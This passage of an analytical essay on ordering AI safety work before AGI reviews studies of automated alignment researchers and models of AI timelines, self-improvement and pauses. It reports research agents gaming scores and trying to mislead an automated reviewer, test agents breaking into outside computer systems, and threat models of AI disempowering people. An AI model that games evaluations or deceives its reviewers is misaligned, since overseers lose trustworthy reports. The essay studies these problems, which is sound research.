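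Scientists can usually recover from bad judgment because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea, and nobody died because of the mistake. But a developer that trusts a mistaken safety assessment may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error, so agents have to do these tasks well the first time.

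Training agents on human approval isn't enough, because people may approve of wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues see two main alternatives. One is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check, and rely on the skill carrying over to harder tasks. But nobody can confirm that it has carried over without being able to check the harder tasks. The other is scalable oversight, which means using AI to extend people's ability to supervise AI. For instance, two agents might debate a claim so that a human judge has to settle only one narrow point. But some of these points will still be hard to judge, and existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

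Some of the proposed research would use questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't to measure whether an oversight method helps the non-experts. In another project, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. Agents might also condense a large collection of papers into a few new studies that people have time to check. The condensed version would be good if another agent could use it to predict the conclusions of the original papers.

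Bowkis and colleagues make their case by argument, without estimating how often a false assessment would get through, and they acknowledge that many of today's errors are easy to catch. They and Carlsmith agree on much of the problem, including the need to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgment. They differ mainly in how early they expect the problem to cause trouble. Carlsmith hopes the field can rely mostly on experiments until good automated researchers exist, whereas Bowkis and colleagues find difficult judgments even in tasks that look routine, such as choosing which misbehaviour to test for.

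### Research with a score

Two studies from 2026 tested how well AI agents do research, and both mainly used Claude Opus 4.8. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures on which progress is easy to measure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents had to find ways to train small open models to show these failures less often.

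For each failure, a group of agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. An agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

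(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 60% on two benchmarks and 0% on a third would score zero overall, so agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on one test. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

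The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, but they were far from complete. In two flattery runs used as comparisons for later experiments, the full system achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also compared 30 runs in which agents started from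 a human idea with 30 in which they didn't, and found no clear difference. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), according to a monitoring system. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer (some cases fell into more than one group). None of the 39 became a reported method. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, but it may share the agents' blind spots, and the 2.4% includes only cheating that it recognized.

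Chen and colleagues also tried something close to one round of the delegation loop. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 brought the early version to 65% on a test covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, but it was optimizing for the same kind of test used to measure its success. Nobody checked whether the improvement would persist through extensive further training on other tasks.

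### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that no benchmark could settle. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The answers weren't online, so the agent couldn't look them up. It had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credit for experiments, and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

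The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the original authors, but dismissed these ideas after trying them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

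The agents' response to criticism is particularly relevant to safety research. They went through dozens of rounds of AI review without getting an acceptance. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers found later, but the agents added caveats rather than redesigning the research. Better fault-finding wouldn't have helped much, because the agents already had the criticism and couldn't use it effectively.

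Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software and saw nearly all the same faults, though newer models may do better.

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why their results differed. The amount of feedback probably explains a good part of it. Chen and colleagues' agents got a reliable score after each attempt and could try again, whereas the agents in the other study had to decide for themselves whether an approach was working. The standards also differed, and it is easier to beat a single day's idea than to match a paper that took months.

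Neither study tests the failure that Bowkis and colleagues fear most. Chen and colleagues chose problems where benchmarks could expose a bad method, and the papers in the other study were bad enough for experts to reject with confidence. The dangerous period would come when agents can write papers that are wrong but that experts accept. If original authors start to accept the agents' papers, that could mean the research has improved or its errors have become harder to spot, and we couldn't tell which from acceptance rates alone.

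### The enabling work that follows

The results make some alignment research a lower priority for humans. If a failure already has good benchmarks, agents can search for training methods at a small fraction of the cost of a human researcher. People can add more by building tests for failures that have none. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, and a model that would learn from earlier generations of AI to predict failures in the next one.

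Building tests makes hard-to-check work easier to check, but somebody has to check the tests. A flawed test would mislead every agent that tried to score well on it. People should probably control test design for longer than they control training methods, even if agents write most of the code. Some tests will also be slow. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour to test, but far fewer if a failure appears only after several days of work.

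Improving human review could save more time than making agents faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing the next generation safely takes 12 months of work, nine on tasks that agents can do and three on judgments that people must make. If agents do their part ten times as fast, the total is

9/10 + 3 = 3.9 months

Agents a hundred times as fast would reduce the total time only to about 3.1 months, while keeping the slower agents and halving the time for human judgment would reduce it to 2.4 months. That saving is worthwhile only if the judgments are as good as before, so research on oversight should measure errors as well as speed.

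Developers could also reduce the risk of shared blind spots by having a different company's model check the work and having people examine a random sample. Models from different companies learn from much of the same data, so the second model would help less than a fully independent checker. Developers could measure how much it helps by deliberately hiding errors in the work.

Some of this work also has a long lead time. The outside organizations on Bowman's list need staff and a reputation before a company asks them to judge a difficult safety case. Grading open-ended research takes experts days per paper, and the questions have to come from unpublished work. Kirgis and colleagues studied AI research in general, so a version for alignment would need alignment researchers willing to share their questions before the answers reached the web.

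## The order of events that the phases assume

Collecting unpublished questions to test automated researchers is worthwhile only if those researchers arrive in time to help with the danger. Every phase framework depends on expectations of this kind about what will happen first. Most of them rely on several of these assumptions:

1. AGI comes before the other large changes that AI will bring.
2. AI becomes useful for research before it becomes seriously dangerous.
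3. Progress is smooth enough to give people warning.
4. The danger is over once people have reached AGI safely.
5. AGI comes soon enough to organize plans around.

A framework may still be useful if one of these assumptions is false, but it will put some of the work in the wrong phase.

### A world that AI has already changed

In Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut think that before AGI arrives, AI could transform the economy, scientific research, the way people form beliefs and make decisions, or the balance of power between companies and governments. Any of these changes could affect who is in charge when AGI arrives and what tools they have. The paper challenges the usual assumption in plans for AGI that it will arrive in a world much like today's.

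The article describes three possible paths without assigning probabilities to them. The table draws on the fuller list of priorities in the newsletter edition, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*

| Path | What happens before AGI | Priorities now |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off rapid progress | Prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to slow down together; leave other changes to superintelligence |
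| Turbocharged economy | Growth and research speed up, many people lose their jobs, and societies learn to handle AI agents by trial and error | Learn to use huge amounts of AI labour well; prepare for strong political will, and for governments that can't keep up |
| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, decide and coordinate | Lay the groundwork for ambitious coordination; find ways to tell which AI tools deserve trust |

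On the silent path, for example, supporters of an international agreement to limit AI training would have to persuade today's officials while most voters were focused on other issues. On the turbocharged path, millions of people who had lost their jobs might demand action, and supporters would need a well-drafted agreement more than publicity.

In her post introducing the article, Lizka Vaintrob warns that most preparation for advanced AI could turn out nearly worthless if earlier systems have already transformed the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan made for today's world achieves 10 units of good on the silent path and 1 on any other, while a more adaptable plan achieves 5 on every path. If *s* is the probability of the silent path, the specialized plan is better when

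10 × s + 1 × (1 − s) > 5

which requires *s* to be above about 44%. A funder doesn't have to think the silent path is certain to plan for it, but does have to think it fairly likely.

Vaintrob and her co-authors consider two reasons for concentrating on the silent path anyway. Progress towards AGI might be too fast for other technologies to develop and spread first, and people working on AI risk might have unusual influence in that world because hardly anyone else would be paying attention. They find neither reason very convincing. Technologies rarely advance in large jumps, and today's systems already seem close to ones that could transform parts of society. As for influence, they suspect that the measures people propose for the silent path often wouldn't help much, though they call this a subjective judgment.

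The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which help the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones didn't, which would look much like the silent path. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But it also cites a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. If AGI came soon, the economy might still look familiar while the politics of AI had already changed considerably, which none of the three paths quite describes.

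If the first assumption is false, rankings fail when they treat AGI as the only change worth preparing for, as *Humanity's Last Prowess* nearly does. Such rankings also miss the chance to influence the order of events. Vaintrob and her co-authors suggest speeding up AI tools for reasoning and coordination, so that people have them before they face superintelligence. These tools might mislead people, but there are other risks too. A commenter on Vaintrob's post warned that a government with authoritarian tendencies might get the best strategic tools first and use them to make its power permanent, without the public knowing that the tools existed. Vaintrob agreed that it matters who gets access.

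### Help before danger

Plans for automated alignment research need AI to become a good researcher while people can still keep it safe at a reasonable cost. Cotton-Barratt proposes a way to describe that cost in *Safety tax functions*. The safety tax is the investment that keeps a dangerous technology safe, as a fraction of the investment in making it more capable:

safety tax = S(C) / C

Here *C* is the total investment in capability so far, and *S*(*C*) is the total investment in safety that a technology at that level needs. Both are in the same units, such as dollars or months of researchers' time.

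Some safety problems need to be solved only once, because the solution can be reused cheaply, as with fire-resistant building materials. Others grow with the technology, as in computer security, where each advance creates new opportunities for attack. Suppose that a technology needs $2 billion of safety work by the time companies have invested $10 billion in its capabilities, a tax of 20%. If that work solves the problem for good, the tax falls to 1% by the time investment in capabilities reaches $200 billion. If the problem instead grows in proportion to that investment, the tax stays at 20% and the safety work costs $40 billion.

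Cotton-Barratt thinks the typical technology combines the two, so the tax rises to a peak and then settles at a lower level. For AI, he expects the peak to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Developers could then keep early AGI safe while the tax is still fairly low, and use its labour to prepare for the peak. This seems plausible if early AGI is too weak to do enormous damage when it misbehaves and people can still check much of what it does.

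The tax also depends on how much risk people will accept. When they understand a problem well, reducing the risk further adds little to the tax. But when they don't know how hard the problem is, as may be the case with AI, the same 10% tax could leave them almost safe or in great danger, and they might not find out which until later.

Events in 2026 only partly fit the second assumption. For the first time, OpenAI classed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had broken into outside organizations' computer systems during tests, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. Yet OpenAI's agents, working alone, still failed at most research tasks that would take a person a day. At least in cybersecurity, a serious danger arrived while AI could give only partial help with research.

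The break-ins are much weaker evidence about whether AI will help with alignment before it can overpower people. The sweet spot that Carlsmith describes in *AI for AI safety* ends when AI could disempower humanity despite people's precautions, and breaking into some organizations is far short of that. He also notes that different kinds of help may have different sweet spots. AI might become useful for coordination, for example, at a lower level of ability than alignment research requires. The skills that make a model dangerous in cybersecurity could also help defenders find and fix weaknesses, or prove mathematically that software is secure.

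Some of the break-ins happened because a company had set up its tests incorrectly. More careful engineering could presumably have prevented those, which suggests that the safety tax for such systems is still fairly low. It also shows that companies can fail to take precautions even when little is required. A plan that relies on a low safety tax during early AGI has to allow for developers who are in a hurry, since Cotton-Barratt's curve describes only what safety requires, not whether developers will do it.

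Carlsmith gives three ways the sweet spot could fail to help. First, AI might become able to disempower people before it is useful enough, so there would be no sweet spot. Second, AI might pass through the sweet spot too quickly. If crossing it would take two years at today's rate of progress, it would take eight months at triple that rate. Third, the sweet spot might last long enough, but people might be unable to get the systems to do their best work on safety.

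Some critics think the first of these is likely. They argue that an AI able to work out how to give AI systems the right goals could also notice that its own goals differ from its developer's, and would have no reason to help. Defenders of the plan reply that people might get useful work out of such a system by supervising it closely. They add that a system only slightly better than human experts may be much easier to align than a superintelligence. Neither side has tested its view on a system this capable, because nobody has built one.

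If AI becomes seriously dangerous before it can automate alignment research, preparing for that automation should not be the top priority, because people would have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could safely use AI's help. Alignment research led by people would deserve higher priority, as would security and ways to slow AI development. The evidence from 2026 is already strong enough to justify giving higher priority to defence against cyberattacks.

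### Warning before acceleration

A phased plan requires people to notice each change of phase and have time to act on it. The main threat to this is that AI may speed up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether a self-sustaining speedup has begun, meaning that AI progress would keep getting faster even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. This is a weaker condition than the paper's strict definition of an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

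In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

a × b × c > 1

The three factors measure how strongly each step in the loop affects the next:

- *a* is the return on research. Algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has also tripled each year, so they set *a* at 1.
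- *b* is the increase in research effort from one additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.
- *c* is how strongly the index responds to better algorithms. They set it at 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.

The product is greater than 1 only if *b* is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each new point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. To estimate *b*, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff more recently reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point. On this estimate, the loop is not yet self-sustaining even with a fourfold gain, which is very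 likely too high. Reaching 15% per point over those 16 points would have required a gain of roughly tenfold.

The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. The model's *a* depends on a 2024 estimate of progress in algorithms, but the paper also mentions a newer estimate of tenfold a year. If that is right and the other inputs stay the same, *a* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain comes to about 4% per point, below either threshold.

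The average over the past two years also differs from the effect of the latest models. If the benefit of each new point rose steadily from zero and averaged 9%, it would now be about 18%, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they think the effect has been growing and that the model can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they can't exclude an extended, rapid acceleration.

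An acceleration might also be temporary. AI helps more with some parts of model development than with others, which could produce what the paper calls growth spurts. Suppose training has two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training about 1.8 times as efficient overall, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises that only to 1.98. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stall because AI can't improve the other process. An observer could easily mistake the spurt for the start of the last phase.

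Ord has studied the mathematics of the most extreme case, in which growth heads towards infinity at a fixed date. He finds this harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time each loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the first new generation of AI takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years (12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months). If every generation takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, however good they are. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't head towards infinity at a fixed date. That would still be enough to upset a phase plan, because people need months or years to respond.

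The Google DeepMind example assumed steady progress, but progress could speed up after the warning. Suppose a government expects the danger in three years and starts a two-year programme at once. If progress triples in speed after six months, the work expected to take another 30 months takes ten, and the danger arrives eight months before the programme finishes.

Rankings that hold work back until a warning appears fail in this case. Work that takes a long time should start earlier, and governments could agree in advance how to respond if certain measurements are reached, so they don't have to negotiate during the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues add that sudden progress would leave less time for technical safeguards and could open large gaps in power between companies that had been close rivals.

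Better measurements would help, but companies hold most of them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting AI, argues that benchmarks aren't enough and that companies should report more about how they use AI internally. Companies resist over concerns about competition, intellectual property and public relations. Cotra thinks publication may be essential, because small government agencies alone can't interpret the evidence quickly enough or create the shared understanding that an alarm requires. Cunningham and colleagues list what to publish, including how much companies spend on running AI for their own research, for which the team could find no data.

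### Danger after a safe arrival

Some frameworks treat the safe arrival of AGI as the end of the dangerous period. MacAskill disputes this in a draft that he wrote in about a day, with heavy use of AI, and posted for comment. He argues that if humanity built superintelligence safely and then a war or pandemic set its technology back by at least a hundred years, the survivors' descendants would have to develop advanced AI and face the alignment problem again. He calls the extra danger "Sisyphus risk", after the king in Greek myth who had to keep rolling the same boulder uphill.

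Let *p* be the probability of an existential catastrophe on the first attempt, and *q* the probability of such a setback after a successful one. If the second attempt is as dangerous as the first, and there are no more setbacks, the total risk is

p + (1 − p) × q × p

Ord has put existential risk this century at about one in six, or 17%. With a *q* of 10%, the total rises to 18.4%.

The increase is small overall but can be large for a particular danger. Ord gave nuclear war about a 0.1% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe this century. If there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war sets civilization back after AGI, and a second transition to AGI carries a 10% existential risk, this adds 0.5 percentage points, making the total risk from nuclear war about six times Ord's figure.

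This assumes that the survivors lose most of what people had learned about alignment. MacAskill thinks they would, because digital storage decays without maintenance, chips wear out, and only a few researchers have the practical knowledge. Commenters were more hopeful, arguing that the new civilization would have strong economic reasons to recover the old one's knowledge and would know from the start that advanced AI was possible and dangerous. Another commenter doubted that setbacks would remain likely for long, since robots don't catch diseases or depend on farming, and a few surviving AI systems could preserve expertise in almost every field.

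The commenters' most important objection concerns what a 10% risk means. It could mean that each attempt independently has a 10% chance of failing, or that there is a 10% chance that alignment is practically impossible and a 90% chance that it is easy. In the second case, a second attempt adds no risk from misalignment once the first has succeeded. The truth is probably between the two, so the formula overstates the danger of a second attempt. MacAskill accepted the point and noted that it makes pandemics more important relative to misalignment, because pandemics depend more on chance.

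If danger continues after AGI, rankings that treat work on war and pandemics as a way to survive until AGI fail. Defences against both should then be built to last, and saving some money for later work makes more sense. MacAskill suggests storing alignment knowledge on paper or microfilm, so that survivors of a catastrophe could read it without a working computer. Few current plans include anything like this, though it would cost very little.

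The first attempt is still the top priority. By MacAskill's calculation, which allows for repeated setbacks, if *p* and *q* are both 10%, reducing *p* by one percentage point does ten times as much good as the same reduction in *q*. He also agreed with a commenter that the first attempt should count as over when people have solved alignment even for superintelligence, so frameworks that end the dangerous period at AGI end it too early, whatever happens afterwards.

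### Planning without AGI

The case for deferring problems depends on when AGI arrives as well as on the order of events. Cotra expects that in the early 2030s AI will be better than the best human experts at any remote computer task. But progress could slow if companies run short of electricity, money or data, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the possible obstacles. If AGI is 30 years away, some of the deferred problems will have done their damage before there is AI labour to deal with them.

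Some people who expect a long wait argue that much of the preparation for AGI would be worthwhile anyway. AI already contributes to weaker versions of several grand challenges that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. It helps people with dangerous biology and cyberattacks, it concentrates data and computing power in a few companies, and governments use it to watch their opponents. A society that handles these problems badly will also be less prepared for AGI when it comes.

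RAND's "no regret" test also works here if we define it as whether a project would be worth doing without AGI. Pathogen monitoring passes, and so does buying military AI from several suppliers, since even today's systems give a single supplier considerable influence. A clause about who owns distant galaxies probably fails, as does a benchmark for automated alignment researchers. A project that fails may still be worth doing, but its supporters need to be more confident about when AGI will arrive.

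Sceptics go further and argue that people know too little about how AGI will work to reduce its risks now. Thirty years ago, many AI researchers tried to write down knowledge and reasoning as explicit rules. The sceptics say that even with a thousand times more money for that research, we would have learned almost nothing about the safety of AGI. If today's designs also fail to lead to AGI, most current safety research will be just as unhelpful. Once scientists understand how to build AGI, a $1 million grant could achieve more than a billionaire's whole fortune would today. The sceptics conclude that basic research on intelligence is the best way to reduce the risk for now.

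This argument is an extreme version of Ord's point about nearsightedness, and it is strongest for technical work on systems very unlike today's. It is much weaker for work on laws, institutions and security, which depend less on how a system works inside, and it gives no reason to ignore systems that have already broken into other people's computers. It also relies on the third assumption, because it requires enough time between learning how AGI will work and having to control it.

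The sceptics may also underestimate how closely AGI's design is related to when it arrives. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it arrives within ten years. If it does, it will most likely descend from today's systems, because there won't have been time to replace them. Safety research on today's systems would then be useful, while money saved for later would come too late. If AGI takes 30 years, the saved money will be more useful. That again favours a portfolio of both, though a sceptic who puts the chance of early arrival at only 5% can reasonably spend much less on today's systems.

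## Shortening or lengthening a phase

Companies and governments can hasten or delay the arrival of AGI, which the sceptics treat as something to forecast. Anyone who sorts work by phase therefore needs a view on how long each phase should last. Without one, they can't tell whether bringing AGI closer, for instance by building data centres, raises or lowers existential risk.

### What a year of waiting costs

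Each year without AGI prolongs humanity's exposure to other dangers, but it also gives researchers time to make AGI safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) analyses this trade-off using a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. State risks, such as nuclear war, build up as long as humanity remains vulnerable to them. Step risks come with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

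Suppose that the background risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year and that a safe AGI would end it. If AGI arrives now, it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another year of research would lower that to 9%. The chances of survival are

AGI now: 1 − 0.10 = 0.900

AGI in a year: 0.999 × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.909

In this example, bringing AGI forward by a year costs nearly one percentage point of survival. To find the break-even point, let *b* be the background risk for the year, *r*₀ the AI risk now and *r*₁ the AI risk after waiting. Waiting is better when

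(1 − b) × (1 − r₁) > 1 − r₀

which is the same as

b < (r₀ − r₁) / (1 − r₁) = 0.01 / 0.91 ≈ 1.1%

Hurrying would make sense only if the background risk were at least 11 times as high, or if it stayed at 0.1% and another year would lower the AI risk by less than about 0.09 percentage points.

The same test applies again every year. If AI risk keeps falling by a tenth of its remaining level each year, waiting remains worthwhile for 22 years. By then, AI risk is just under 1%, and the overall chance of survival is about 97%.

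The case for waiting is even stronger on McAleese's own numbers. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that by about one percentage point. He put the total from all state risks at only 0.003% a year, using estimates from Ord's *The Precipice*.

Other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, matter more. McAleese puts their combined step risk at about 8% this century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.08% a year, close to the background risk in the example. Even if his guess about alignment research were ten times too optimistic, waiting would still be better.

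But these risks may not arrive evenly. Suppose a technology with an 8% risk is due next year, and a safe superintelligence would remove the danger. With McAleese's figures, building superintelligence now gives a 50% chance of survival, while waiting a year gives 0.92 × 0.51, or about 47%. Waiting five years gives 0.92 × 0.55, or nearly 51%. A short delay can therefore be worse than none even when a longer one is better. McAleese would rather slow the other dangerous technologies as well, to gain time for alignment without facing those dangers first.

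All of this assumes that AI risk falls while people wait. McAleese acknowledges that it could rise instead, for example if war ended cooperation between countries or computing power became so cheap that many more groups could build a superintelligence.

### The interests of people now alive

Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reaches a very different answer by considering only the interests of people who already exist and counting their deaths. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

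He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

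which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

Delaying a launch by a year can lower existential risk and still shorten the expected lives of people now alive. If they have an average of 40 years left, their chance of dying each year is 2.5%, which is 25 times the background risk in the earlier example. Under Bostrom's assumptions, launching at 10% risk gives them an expected 1,260 more years of life, while waiting a year for the risk to fall to 9% gives them about 1,244.

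The table gives some of Bostrom's results. The yearly fall is proportional, so at 10% a year a risk of 20% becomes 18%.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
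| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait brings most of the benefit, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting brings little.

Some of these results depend on how much people value the distant future. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately. If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after AGI would also be twice as good, it is again best to launch immediately.

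Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before AGI-level systems exist and a deliberate pause between building them and deploying them widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, and much more slowly after that. The first 16 months of the pause cut the risk by nearly half, while five years of earlier research at 5% a year would cut it by less than a quarter.

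If AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20% or 50%, people who could control both the wait for AGI and the pause before launch should skip the wait and pause for 16 months. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would also let the length of the pause depend on safety tests. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

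The advice to hurry depends on assumed rates of progress and on somebody being able to stop once AGI-level systems exist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, work might move to military projects or to less careful countries, or a temporary pause might become permanent. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead working on safety, but he thinks today's leads are only a few months.

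He leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The paper therefore can't show that enabling AGI reduces existential risk. It gives people alive today a reason to accept more of that risk, especially if they are old or ill.

The model also gives longevity research a clearer role than it has in *Humanity's Last Prowess*. If people lived much longer before AGI, they would lose less with each year of waiting. In Bostrom's scenario where AGI-level systems already exist and the risk is 50%, lowering the death rate during the pause to that of a healthy 20-year-old lengthens the best pause from 16 months to more than six years. Longevity research could then help reduce existential risk indirectly, by making people more willing to wait.

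### The case for a long halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for stopping well before that point, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers misaligned superintelligence a likely cause of human extinction. They think even a 10% chance of that is unacceptable, and that AI companies are not on track to solve alignment in time.

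They propose an agreement led by the United States and China, the two countries that do most of the leading AI development. It would work as follows:

- Training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal. This is below the amount that developers used for some well-known models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
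- Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.
- Governments would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing models and developing safe, specialized ones.

The research ban is needed because a limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today will need fewer than 10²² in just over four years, and nobody will have to report training it. At the tenfold yearly improvement that Cunningham and colleagues also mention, that would take two years.

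Scher and colleagues give several reasons for not waiting until AGI is closer. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a late halt might come after someone has trained a dangerous one. Governments would then have to control how people use the model as well as prevent further training. Chips would also have spread to more places, including secret ones. They also argue that the fast progress Bostrom expects during a late pause might not happen, because early AGI systems might be too weak to solve alignment, or people might be unable to trust them.

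A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but Scher and colleagues want an agreement that can last longer in case alignment is very hard. Governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had a record of several years' success and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also want strong controls on misuse.

Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, harming the industry, ending the American lead and creating some openings for authoritarian governments. But they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more than the agreement would. They also accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

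Part of the dispute is about facts. Someone who thinks the starting risk is 80%, and that it falls by a tenth each year, should wait almost 14 years even in Bostrom's basic model. If the starting risk is 10%, the dispute is mainly about whose interests count, because the same model favours an immediate launch but someone who also cares about future generations has a good reason to wait.

Both proposals need ways to verify that a developer has stopped. These take time to build, and countries have to agree on them, so research on monitoring chips and inspecting data centres belongs in the present phase. Bostrom's plan would be very hard to carry out without verification if several companies or countries reached AGI at about the same time.

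### Work that is possible only near AGI

Readers could confuse Bostrom's advice to hurry with a weaker argument that Steven Byrnes criticizes in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*. Some safety work has to wait until AGI is very close. For example, nobody can check AGI's code for bugs before the code exists. Some people conclude that AGI should come sooner so that this work can begin.

Byrnes replies that the final stage will come anyway, and researchers can do the work then. Bringing it forward by *N* years is like putting all the safety researchers to sleep for *N* years and waking them when it begins. They would have the same final stage but lose the work they could have done during those *N* years. Bostrom can answer that people would die during those *N* years if the final stage came later, but someone concerned only with existential risk can't use that reply.

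Byrnes also rejects moving all the money and researchers to the final stage. Researchers would know more then, but they would have little time, because a less careful developer might be close behind. They might also discover too late to start again that the whole design was unsafe.

After a commenter objected that hardly anyone makes the crude argument for hurrying, Byrnes added what he called its "more sensible cousin". This argument, the strongest reply to him, is that reaching the final stage sooner could make it longer. Developers who discover how to build AGI while chips are scarce can't immediately run huge numbers of copies or train much larger systems. After decades of chip production, they could do both right away, and progress through the final stage may be very fast.

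With Bostrom's rates, a year in the early part of the pause lowers risk about as much as five to ten years of research before AGI. Hurrying by one year would then lower risk overall if it lengthened the early part of the pause by more than about 5 to 11 weeks. That is a small extension, so the reply would be strong if hurrying reliably produced it.

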